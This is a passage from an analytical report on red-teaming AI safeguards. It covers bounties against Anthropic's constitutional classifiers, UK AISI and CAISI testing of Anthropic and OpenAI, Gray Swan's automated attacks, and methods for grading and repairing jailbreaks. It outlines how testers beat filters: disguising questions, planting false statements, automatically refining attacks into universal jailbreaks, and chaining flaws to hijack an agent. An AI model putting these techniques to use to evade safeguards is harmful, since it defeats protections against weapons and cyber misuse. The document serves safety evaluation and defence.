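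Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These can differ widely. If Shade made 200 attempts at each of 50 scenarios and succeeded exactly once in 25 of them, it would succeed in 0.25% of attempts but in half of the scenarios. In Beam's results, attempts rarely succeeded on any topic, but Shade succeeded at least once in most of the scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half of those on biological and chemical weapons.

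Reflection calls the biology and chemistry results strong. They are better than the other results, but "fewer than half" is modest for weapons of this kind, and 200 attempts is not many when GAO's investigator collected 325 responses from ChatGPT by hand. Beam's weights, like Ergo's, are public, so an attacker can keep trying indefinitely on a private copy.

The report also shows how much more an adaptive tester can find. In Reflection's own prompt injection tests, one fixed message succeeded in 3.1% of episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% on the other. With a short warning in the agent's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Shade succeeded in most of its injection scenarios, but it worked in different agent software, so the warning may not have been in place. Reflection notes that its fixed attack does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

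Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against Claude than against Beam, and Reflection advises caution in comparing models. Reflection used the testing throughout Beam's development, as Amazon did with Chatterbox for Nova 2, but it does not say that it withheld the attacks from the people who trained the model. It lists the topics where Shade's attacks usually succeeded as its next priority but does not report fixing them. The warning that worked so well against the fixed message is part of Mirror, Reflection's agent software, so anyone who runs Beam in different software has to add it.

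## Bounties and government testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards

Testers in Gray Swan's contests did not know which model they were attacking. Participants in Anthropic's bounty knew the model, the questions it was supposed to refuse and the general design of the filters around it. British and American government testers who attacked versions of the same filters knew much more, including where earlier testers had got past them.

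### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company makes them. Engineers write a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden content. A language model turns the list into many example questions and answers, which the engineers use to train the filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same project, gives mustard as an example of a permitted recipe and mustard gas as a forbidden one. One filter checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it is produced and can cut it off mid-sentence. Anthropic built both to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't block help with other harms such as fraud.

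In 2024 Anthropic offered a bounty, a payment to outsiders for failures they report, through the security company HackerOne. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filters blocked them at least three times. Each tester received ten questions about such weapons and had to find one method that got answers to all ten. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

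A language model graded the answers against checklists based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. For most of the programme, testers could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed.

Over two months, testers submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required answers to contain all of the detail in the unguarded model's answers instead of half, no report answered more than five questions, and the best tester's reports together answered six. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and the hours testers reported that the testing took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this estimate may be too high.

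The main result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reason that building such a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them because he cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. In a simplified version of their model, a weapon takes ten steps and the novice has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, about what the best tester achieved. If the steps are independent and he needs a detailed answer every time, his chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In reality the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a method that works on one question tends to work on similar ones. He could also look up a missing step elsewhere.

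Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. He has a point, since seven answers out of ten could be very useful to someone with a chemistry degree. But Anthropic did pay for partial successes and published how many there were.

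Some of those successes were also less serious than they looked. Sharma and colleagues found that the testers with the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist. One report did appear to answer everything, but only because a programming error let some text through after the filter had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it as a failure of the filters, though the error would have been just as useful to an attacker.

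The prototype's much bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That was too many refusals for a commercial product, so the bounty tested an experimental system rather than a deployed one.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then trained a cheaper and less strict version of the filters to block information on chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters.

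The original bounty hunters had not attacked this version, so Anthropic invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. The test had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told people immediately whether they had passed each one. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who failed that question.

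In the first five days, no participant got past the filters on all eight questions. Four did in the last two days, one with a method that Anthropic accepted as universal and another with a method it called borderline. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. A real attacker gets no grades and would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they work. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could update them and investigate users who keep setting them off. The grader made a few mistakes, but Anthropic calculated that only 0.26% of the grader's decisions would have changed if it had worked properly.

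The new version refused less than the prototype, which may partly explain why only the new version broke. The demonstration also had fewer questions, a narrower topic and instant feedback.

| | Prototype, 2024 bounty | Version of February 2025 | Successor of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Estimated hours of testing | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |
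| Refusals | about 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | too high for practical use | 23.7% | about 1% |

OpenAI has run similar bounties covering biological weapons. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions, first from ChatGPT Agent and then from GPT-5. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation, which is harder and more realistic than what Anthropic required. The version for GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had only five questions. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company made the bounty a permanent private programme in July 2026 and doubled the top prize to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public will learn what they find only if OpenAI chooses to publish it.

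### What the government testers received

On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, had been testing the companies' safeguards. Both had taken part voluntarily.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the filters before release and versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then adapt it to each layer of protection in turn. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the filters' design, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests. The testers could see the filter's score for each attempt. At critical times, the two sides were in touch every day.

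OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave UK AISI much the same access. Testers could also read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so the testers could examine the others, and it stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

The testers found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. At Anthropic, some attacks misled the filters with false statements planted in the text, and others disguised the question or the answer so that the filters did not recognise it. The testers also built a program that improved a weak attack step by step until it became universal. At OpenAI, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025, as the company prepared and released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some were about the filters, and others were about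 how OpenAI had set up the product, which left ways for harmful content to get in or out unchecked.

OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its rules, and further training of its filters. It also kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against its monitors and used them to measure later versions. UK AISI then tested again, and the two teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The testers could evidently still find a universal jailbreak by the end, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

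CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. It found two ordinary software flaws that looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, and a tester with less time might have dismissed them as harmless. After more work, the testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

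### A repair from report to retest

OpenAI completed its fix in one day, but its post does not describe a retest. Anthropic has published much more about a slower repair to its constitutional classifiers.

One filter judged only the question and the other judged only the answer, so a harmful exchange could get through if neither half looked harmful enough by itself. Some winners of the February 2025 demonstration had already used disguised wording. The government testers then found a universal jailbreak of this general type, and Anthropic decided to restructure the filters instead of blocking that one attack.

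*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes what appears to be the same restructuring. It doesn't attribute the change to any particular report, but the weaknesses it addresses match those in Anthropic's post, and the researchers thank both institutes for testing various versions. They replaced separate filters on questions and answers with a single filter that sees both together. This addresses a whole class of failures, because many different attacks relied on questions and answers being checked separately.

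Anthropic then paid bounty hunters to attack the old and new designs. It counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew out at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gave on more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, so the rate per query fell by more than half. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the new design did so, and it took 100 hours.

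The new filter cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the engineers put a small, cheap filter in front of it that passed on only suspicious conversations. Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries to this two-stage version and found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

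The final version replaces the lightweight filter with a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. The probe adds almost no computation because the model performs those calculations anyway. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that got the model to answer all eight questions.

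Anthropic ran this version on real traffic from 1 December 2025. The company gives no date for the government testers' report, but nearly ten months passed between the end of the demonstration and this trial. A developer can block a known prompt in a day, but redesigning and retraining the filters, then recruiting people to attack them again, takes much longer.

The retest supports the redesign, though less firmly than the falling rates suggest. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there was about a one-in-nine chance that they would produce one or none. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two versions. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for partial successes, and gave testers sample questions with their checklists. The added help should have made the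 later tests harder for the safeguards to pass, but the lower pay for partial successes may have reduced the number of reports.

Whether the one attack on the final version was a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. It drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, at half the unguarded model's detail. That meets the definition in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires a jailbreak to work on "a majority" of the questions, but not the stricter standard in their results, which required all eight.

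Anthropic's comparison of false refusals also overstates the new version's improvement. Anthropic announced an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design at 0.073% in actual use, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate versions refused even less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much clearer, and it matters for safety because a company is more likely to leave a filter switched on if it uses little compute.

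### Informed testers against blind ones

Testers who know more about the safeguards should find more weaknesses per hour. Anthropic's government testers could see when one attempt scored slightly better than the last and continue in that direction, whereas a blind tester learns only that a request failed. They also knew which weaknesses Anthropic had already found, so they did not spend time rediscovering them. When OpenAI switched off one safeguard, UK AISI could look for weaknesses in the next. A blind tester has to get past the first safeguard to reach those weaknesses, and if the tester never does, the developer may not learn about them until an attacker finds them.

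Anthropic reports that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. That is plausible, but neither company has said how many hours the institutes spent, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of discovery. The best published comparison involves the two-stage filter, which withstood the bounty hunters but not the outside experts. But Cunningham and colleagues do not say what the experts had been told, and the experts' skill and automated tools may explain the difference.

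Informed testing can also simulate a patient attacker. A hostile government has months to learn by trial and error what Anthropic told its testers on the first day, or it could steal the documents or recruit an employee. A company cannot pay outsiders to work blindly for a year before each release, so it gives them the information and hopes they find the same weaknesses in weeks. Cryptographers similarly assume that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key.

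The analogy is limited because, as OpenAI itself says, no attacker would get everything the institutes got. An outsider cannot read the monitors' reasoning and loses their account if they set off too many warnings. Some of the failures that UK AISI found might therefore never happen in practice. Developers can learn what to repair from a count of these failures, but they can learn little about how likely an ordinary criminal is to succeed. To find that out, testers have to behave like ordinary criminals, as GAO's investigators did.

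GAO's results also show what the informed tests left out. Both ChatGPT and Claude gave GAO viable information months after the companies had announced their improvements. GAO asked about explosives and the electrical grid, while Anthropic's filters and UK AISI's work with OpenAI concerned other weapons, so the results don't conflict. But testers who receive a developer's list of forbidden requests will probably spend most of their time on it. A blind tester working without one may try something the developer never considered.

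UK AISI also could not test account bans, because OpenAI had switched them off. OpenAI infers from the number of warnings that its monitoring would probably have caught anyone developing such an attack and eventually led to a ban. This is reasonable, but UK AISI could not confirm it. In GAO's tests, one company suspended the undercover account only after the testing was over. That company may not have been OpenAI, and the topic was different, but the delay is a good reason to test bans instead of assuming that they work in time.

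The institutes are more independent than a hired firm such as ActiveFence because they do not depend on the companies for money. But they needed the companies' permission for everything they saw, and they later tested repairs they had helped with. The companies also wrote the public account of what went wrong. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts for the findings, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does the same. GAO, by contrast, published its own report, which included the companies' replies.

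In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and security, says that commercial models have become harder to jailbreak with each release. His impression is independent of the companies' claims and agrees with them, but it rests on one researcher's experience rather than measurement.

Anthropic regards public bounties and expert testing as complementary. Informed testers are most useful early, while engineers can still redesign the safeguards. Once the product is finished, different people should attack it without help, with bans enforced and preferably without warning. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has described such a test.

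### The government programmes in 2026

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that the centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, and developers may hand over models with some or all safeguards removed.

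The new members may not get the same kind of testing as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests* reports that Google DeepMind promised access to its models and data, while Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and did not name a model. A capability test of a model without safeguards would not show whether the filters around Gemini or Copilot can stop an attacker.

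The government's newer tests also concern capabilities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a classified assessment of how well AI models can hack. Developers who take part may have to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

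*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration settled the details of the tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House had still not published those details in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, but the White House could publish the rules for reporting results without revealing any questions.

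CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre may still be independent of the companies it tests, but it is less clearly independent of politicians who want a particular model released or held back, and outsiders can no longer read its research to judge its work.

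British testing of American models now also depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release. It reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the institute can again look for weaknesses in models before they are released.

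## How the cases differ in choosing threats, judging answers and making repairs

The five cases differ in who paid, who was blind and who judged the answers, and also in what happened afterwards:

| | ActiveFence for Amazon | GAO | CCDH on ChatGPT | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was blind | Apparently the testers, to Amazon's view of the weak points | The companies, to the test | OpenAI, to the test | Testers, to the models' names; developers, to the prompts | Anthropic, to the attacks; testers, to little |
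| Who paid | Amazon | US government | CCDH | UK AISI and AI companies | Anthropic for the bounties, governments for their own testers |
| Source of the threat | Amazon's policy | Experts GAO consulted | Earlier research and self-harm forums | Scenarios set by the organisers | Anthropic's list of forbidden weapons content |
| Skill and time | Experts; hours unpublished | Investigators posing as novices; under 12 hours each | Researchers; up to two hours per list | Almost 2,000 people of mixed skill; four weeks | 183 active bounty hunters in 2024, about 4,700 hours; government hours unpublished |
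| Grader | Presumably ActiveFence | GAO with outside experts | CCDH staff | Automated judge, with appeals to UK AISI | Mostly automated, using checklists |
| What was published | Flag rates without the grading rule | Findings and company replies, no prompts | Rates and all 60 prompts | Success rates, some under code names | Results, hours and the filters' general design |
| What changed | Amazon reported no fixes | All four companies said they had improved their safeguards | OpenAI changed ChatGPT that autumn without crediting CCDH | Sponsoring labs received the attacks | Anthropic redesigned the filters and paid people to attack them again |

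Anthropic's testers were the least blind, and their work led to the best-documented repair. Engineers need to know a failure in detail to repair it, but a tester who shares those details loses some of the secrecy that makes a later test convincing.

### What a threat scenario has to specify

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and forbids it to reveal who the murderer is. A tester needs more than the name of the harm, "spoiling books", to know what to do. A usable scenario might describe a reader who wants to know who the murderer is in a novel that came out last week. He has a free account, has never tried to trick a chatbot, and will give up after half an hour. The chatbot fails if he can name the murderer by then.

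A threat description covers the harm, the actor, the actor's access, skill and time, and the point of failure. Changing any of these can change the result. A chatbot that withstands half an hour of questions from a casual reader may fail within a week against a journalist who wants to embarrass the publisher. The tester should define the point of failure in advance, as GAO did, because otherwise she can pick the worst answer afterwards and call it the failure.

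Real scenarios need more detail. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses he exploits, his techniques, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends identifying what the attacker can already do and which bottleneck the model would remove. If he lacks only a target, testing whether the model can write his code measures the wrong thing.

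Few developers publish scenarios like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks, and only Meta and xAI gave concrete scenarios or causal pathways. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company for much less than the black-market price. Including the price is useful because it lets readers compare the model with what a criminal could already buy.

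### Four places to find threats

A developer's policy is the easiest place to start when choosing threats, and Amazon's test started there. Everyone knows roughly what counts as a violation, and the developer can hardly dispute that violations matter. But the test then has the same gaps as the policy, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk it has not already listed.

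Experts can add threats that a developer missed and can judge which steps of an attack are hard, as GAO's experts did. They also tend to know one field well, so the choice of experts partly determines which threats are chosen. Microsoft is trying to draw on a wider range of expertise through an alliance of universities and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks.

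Observed misuse is the best evidence of what people will attempt. CCDH used posts from self-harm forums. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations. It recommends testing models the way attackers use them, as agents that write and run code. However, a tester who relies on past cases will be late to test for new kinds of misuse and will miss any that nobody noticed.

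The last option is to invite people to attack whatever they like. Gray Swan let testers choose their methods but fixed the scenarios. Anthropic gives testers more freedom in a newer programme, which accepts reports of any potential cyber jailbreak in its model Claude Fable 5. Outsiders may well try things that no policy writer or expert would think of, but they also favour attacks that are easy or pay well.

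A sensible test would take most of its scenarios from the policy and from known misuse, and reserve a fixed share of the testing hours, perhaps a fifth, for threats that neither covers.

### Scale AI's criticism of academic red teaming

Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients, thinks much academic red teaming studies the wrong threats. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testers should prioritise checking a product against a clear specification of what it must not do over testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles, because harm depends on how the product is used. A tool for novelists may have to describe a crime that a maths tutor for children should refuse to discuss, and a tester without a specification cannot tell which answer is a failure.

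Wang and colleagues also want threat models, their term for the attacker's goals, resources and access, to resemble real attacks in details such as whether attackers know which model they face, how many attackers there are, and whether they can keep sending queries. They complain that conference papers keep adding risk categories, benchmarks and attack methods instead.

Chatbot researchers often look for a single message that breaks the model. Wang and colleagues consider defending against such messages the easier problem, because filters handle them fairly well and developers can quickly patch the exceptions. Models trained to resist single messages remain highly vulnerable in longer conversations. GAO's results fit this argument, since its prewritten prompts failed and its improvised conversations worked.

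Wang and colleagues also object to attacks that need unlimited queries, because in practice a company can ban the attacker's account. With open models, some researchers instead underestimate the attacker. They assume that someone who has the weights will only write clever prompts, when that person could also retrain the model.

The roadmap's main weakness is that it relies on companies' specifications, so a company that permits almost everything will pass a test against its own rules. Wang and colleagues concede that such tests may not capture risks to society, and that researchers who want to study those risks would need their own definition of harm. They worry that people will disagree about any such definition. That is a good reason for caution over political bias or crude jokes, but a much weaker one over bombings, where GAO didn't need a company's policy to recognize a failure. When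 a company has published good rules, a tester can use both those rules and their own definition of harm, as CCDH did with ChatGPT.

### One set of answers, four failure rates

In a hypothetical example, a tester holds 20 conversations with the publisher's chatbot about a novel with six suspects, and gets ten answers in each. In two conversations, the chatbot names the murderer once. In three others, it never names him but clears the other five suspects, one per answer. In each of three more, it clears a single suspect.

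| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer names the murderer | 2 of 200 answers | 1% |
| An answer reveals anything about the solution | 20 of 200 answers | 10% |
| The reader can work out the murderer by the end of a conversation | 5 of 20 conversations | 25% |
| At least one reader can work out the murderer | 1 of 1 chatbot | 100% |

All four rates are correct, and the chatbot's answers are the same in every row. OpenAI's 0.9% and GAO's verdict on ChatGPT differed in the same way.

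The failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team that tries one jailbreak and succeeds will report a failure rate of 100%, but if it had also made 99 failed attempts, the rate would be 1%.

Oathout and colleagues report that in September 2026 Scale ran its own cyber test, sending six models 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged every answer by a single rule, counting it as a violation if it was offensive in orientation, meaning useful for attack rather than defence, and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. All the closed frontier models stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

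The 44% amounts to about 814 violations, but it doesn't show how many were serious. Scale's general grading method, which Oathout and colleagues describe in the same post, is better suited to judging severity because it scores the request and the response separately.

The grader first scores the user's request without having read the answer, because the same request would look more malicious after a dangerous answer than after a harmless one. Other testers could easily copy this form of blinding. The grader then scores the response by what the user would still have to supply to cause harm. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, whereas working code only has to be directed at a target.

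The two scores together determine the severity, from P2 (medium) to P0 (critical). Giving a user a working scanner is a medium failure if he asked for a tool to check his own code, but a critical one if he has named a victim. Graders ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester", and they score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as providing it. Under this method, the three conversations in which the chatbot cleared five suspects would count as full spoilers.

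Scale's test also departs from the advice in its own roadmap. Every prompt was a single message, the kind of attack Wang and colleagues considered easiest to stop. The scores of under 1% are therefore weak evidence about attacks that span several messages.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Scale's method grades a conversation, but a developer who receives a jailbreak report also has to decide how urgent the technique is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things:

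- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The scores add up to a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the grading stops at level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research in general should measure uplift over conventional tools.

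The baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it becomes more lenient as the industry's models improve. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so once several companies have released models that can do something dangerous, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model gets a low grade. A developer that makes the comparison itself also has an interest in finding that other models already have the ability, so an outside grader would help.

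### From a finding to a repair

A full repair has seven steps. Engineers reproduce the failure, grade its severity, find the layer of safeguards that let it through and choose a fix. They then check the fix for false refusals, test it again with prompts its developers have not seen, and monitor real use. Companies rarely publish all of this, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers most of it for one case.

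Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against cyber misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

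Anthropic had Amazon's report and evidence, so it could reproduce the results. It gave the same tasks to other models to judge how severe the results were. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that this was a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

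The layer that failed was the filter, or classifier. The failed layer is often harder to identify, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together, as UK AISI did at OpenAI. If a filter and the model's own training stop exactly the same attacks, having both may protect no better than having one.

The fix depends on the layer and on whether the harm takes one answer or many, since many answers leave time for a ban. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

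The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. To measure such errors, a developer needs realistic examples of legitimate work. Scale Labs used 2,390 real interactions from a student cyber-defence competition to study how often models refuse defenders. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a repair in the other direction, in which Anthropic's engineers rewrote the biology classifier's rules to allow more benign research, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests.

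The retest is the least convincing part of the Fable 5 account. The 99% figure covers the technique Anthropic had just trained the classifier to block, so it shows little about similar techniques. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but gives no numbers from those tests. Anthropic restored access on 1 July and opened its programme for reporting further jailbreaks, which provides some of the monitoring.

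OpenAI describes a better combination of tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company retested earlier jailbreaks to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned, and ran new automated attacks to look for others. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier level, before counting any other safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether the people who trained Astra had seen those requests. The company also expected the safeguards to cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted.

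A covert tester who withholds the prompts and transcripts stops this sequence at the first step, while publishing every prompt, as CCDH did, invalidates the retest.

A tester could avoid both problems by randomly splitting the prompts, giving the company one half and keeping the other to test the repaired system. If the system does well on the first half and badly on the second, the company has patched the examples it was given instead of fixing the weakness.

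The sequence can also stop after the fix. For example, there is no public retest of GAO's attacks. A company could report a retest without publishing its prompts by giving the number of new attempts, the testers' hours, the grading rule and the false-refusal rate before and after the fix.

### What test result would stop a release?

Developers say much more about who decides on a release than about what test result would block it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Ten companies got at least 50% for their go/no-go decision procedures, but none got more than 10% for setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

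Some companies put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company combines such a figure with the probability it would accept, so a tester can't work out how many successful attacks would be too many. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

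These scores are for documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. The study also assessed an older version of Anthropic's framework, but the newer versions still do not supply the missing number. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead.

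Anthropic promises that its protections against chemical and biological weapons will include filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. That is close to a testable standard, because the company published how those filters performed. But Anthropic would have to specify whether "first" means the prototype that withstood the bounty or the February 2025 version that failed in the public demonstration. Anthropic now also publishes reports on its models' overall risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the new approach, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

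Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) requires safeguards to bring a dangerous model's remaining risk to "an acceptable level". In judging this, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This has the same weakness as Amazon's comparison with its rivals, because a careless competitor makes Google's model look more acceptable.

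In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It has since added a separate framework for legal requirements in California and the EU, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the older one the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the older framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, so the rule evidently had some effect. But OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low.

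Numerical thresholds are difficult to set. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that attackers find new vulnerabilities while defenders patch old ones, and that both use the same capabilities. A threshold could soon be out of date, but a company could set a new one for each release. It might commit to holding a model back if any of 50 skilled testers, each with 40 hours and no help from the company, obtained a workable plan for a specified attack.

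The law may discourage such commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is easier to prove when a company has committed to a number than when it has promised only "acceptable" risk. Regulators could remove this advantage of vague promises by requiring every large developer to state a threshold before testing begins.

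## How much evidence a passed or failed test gives

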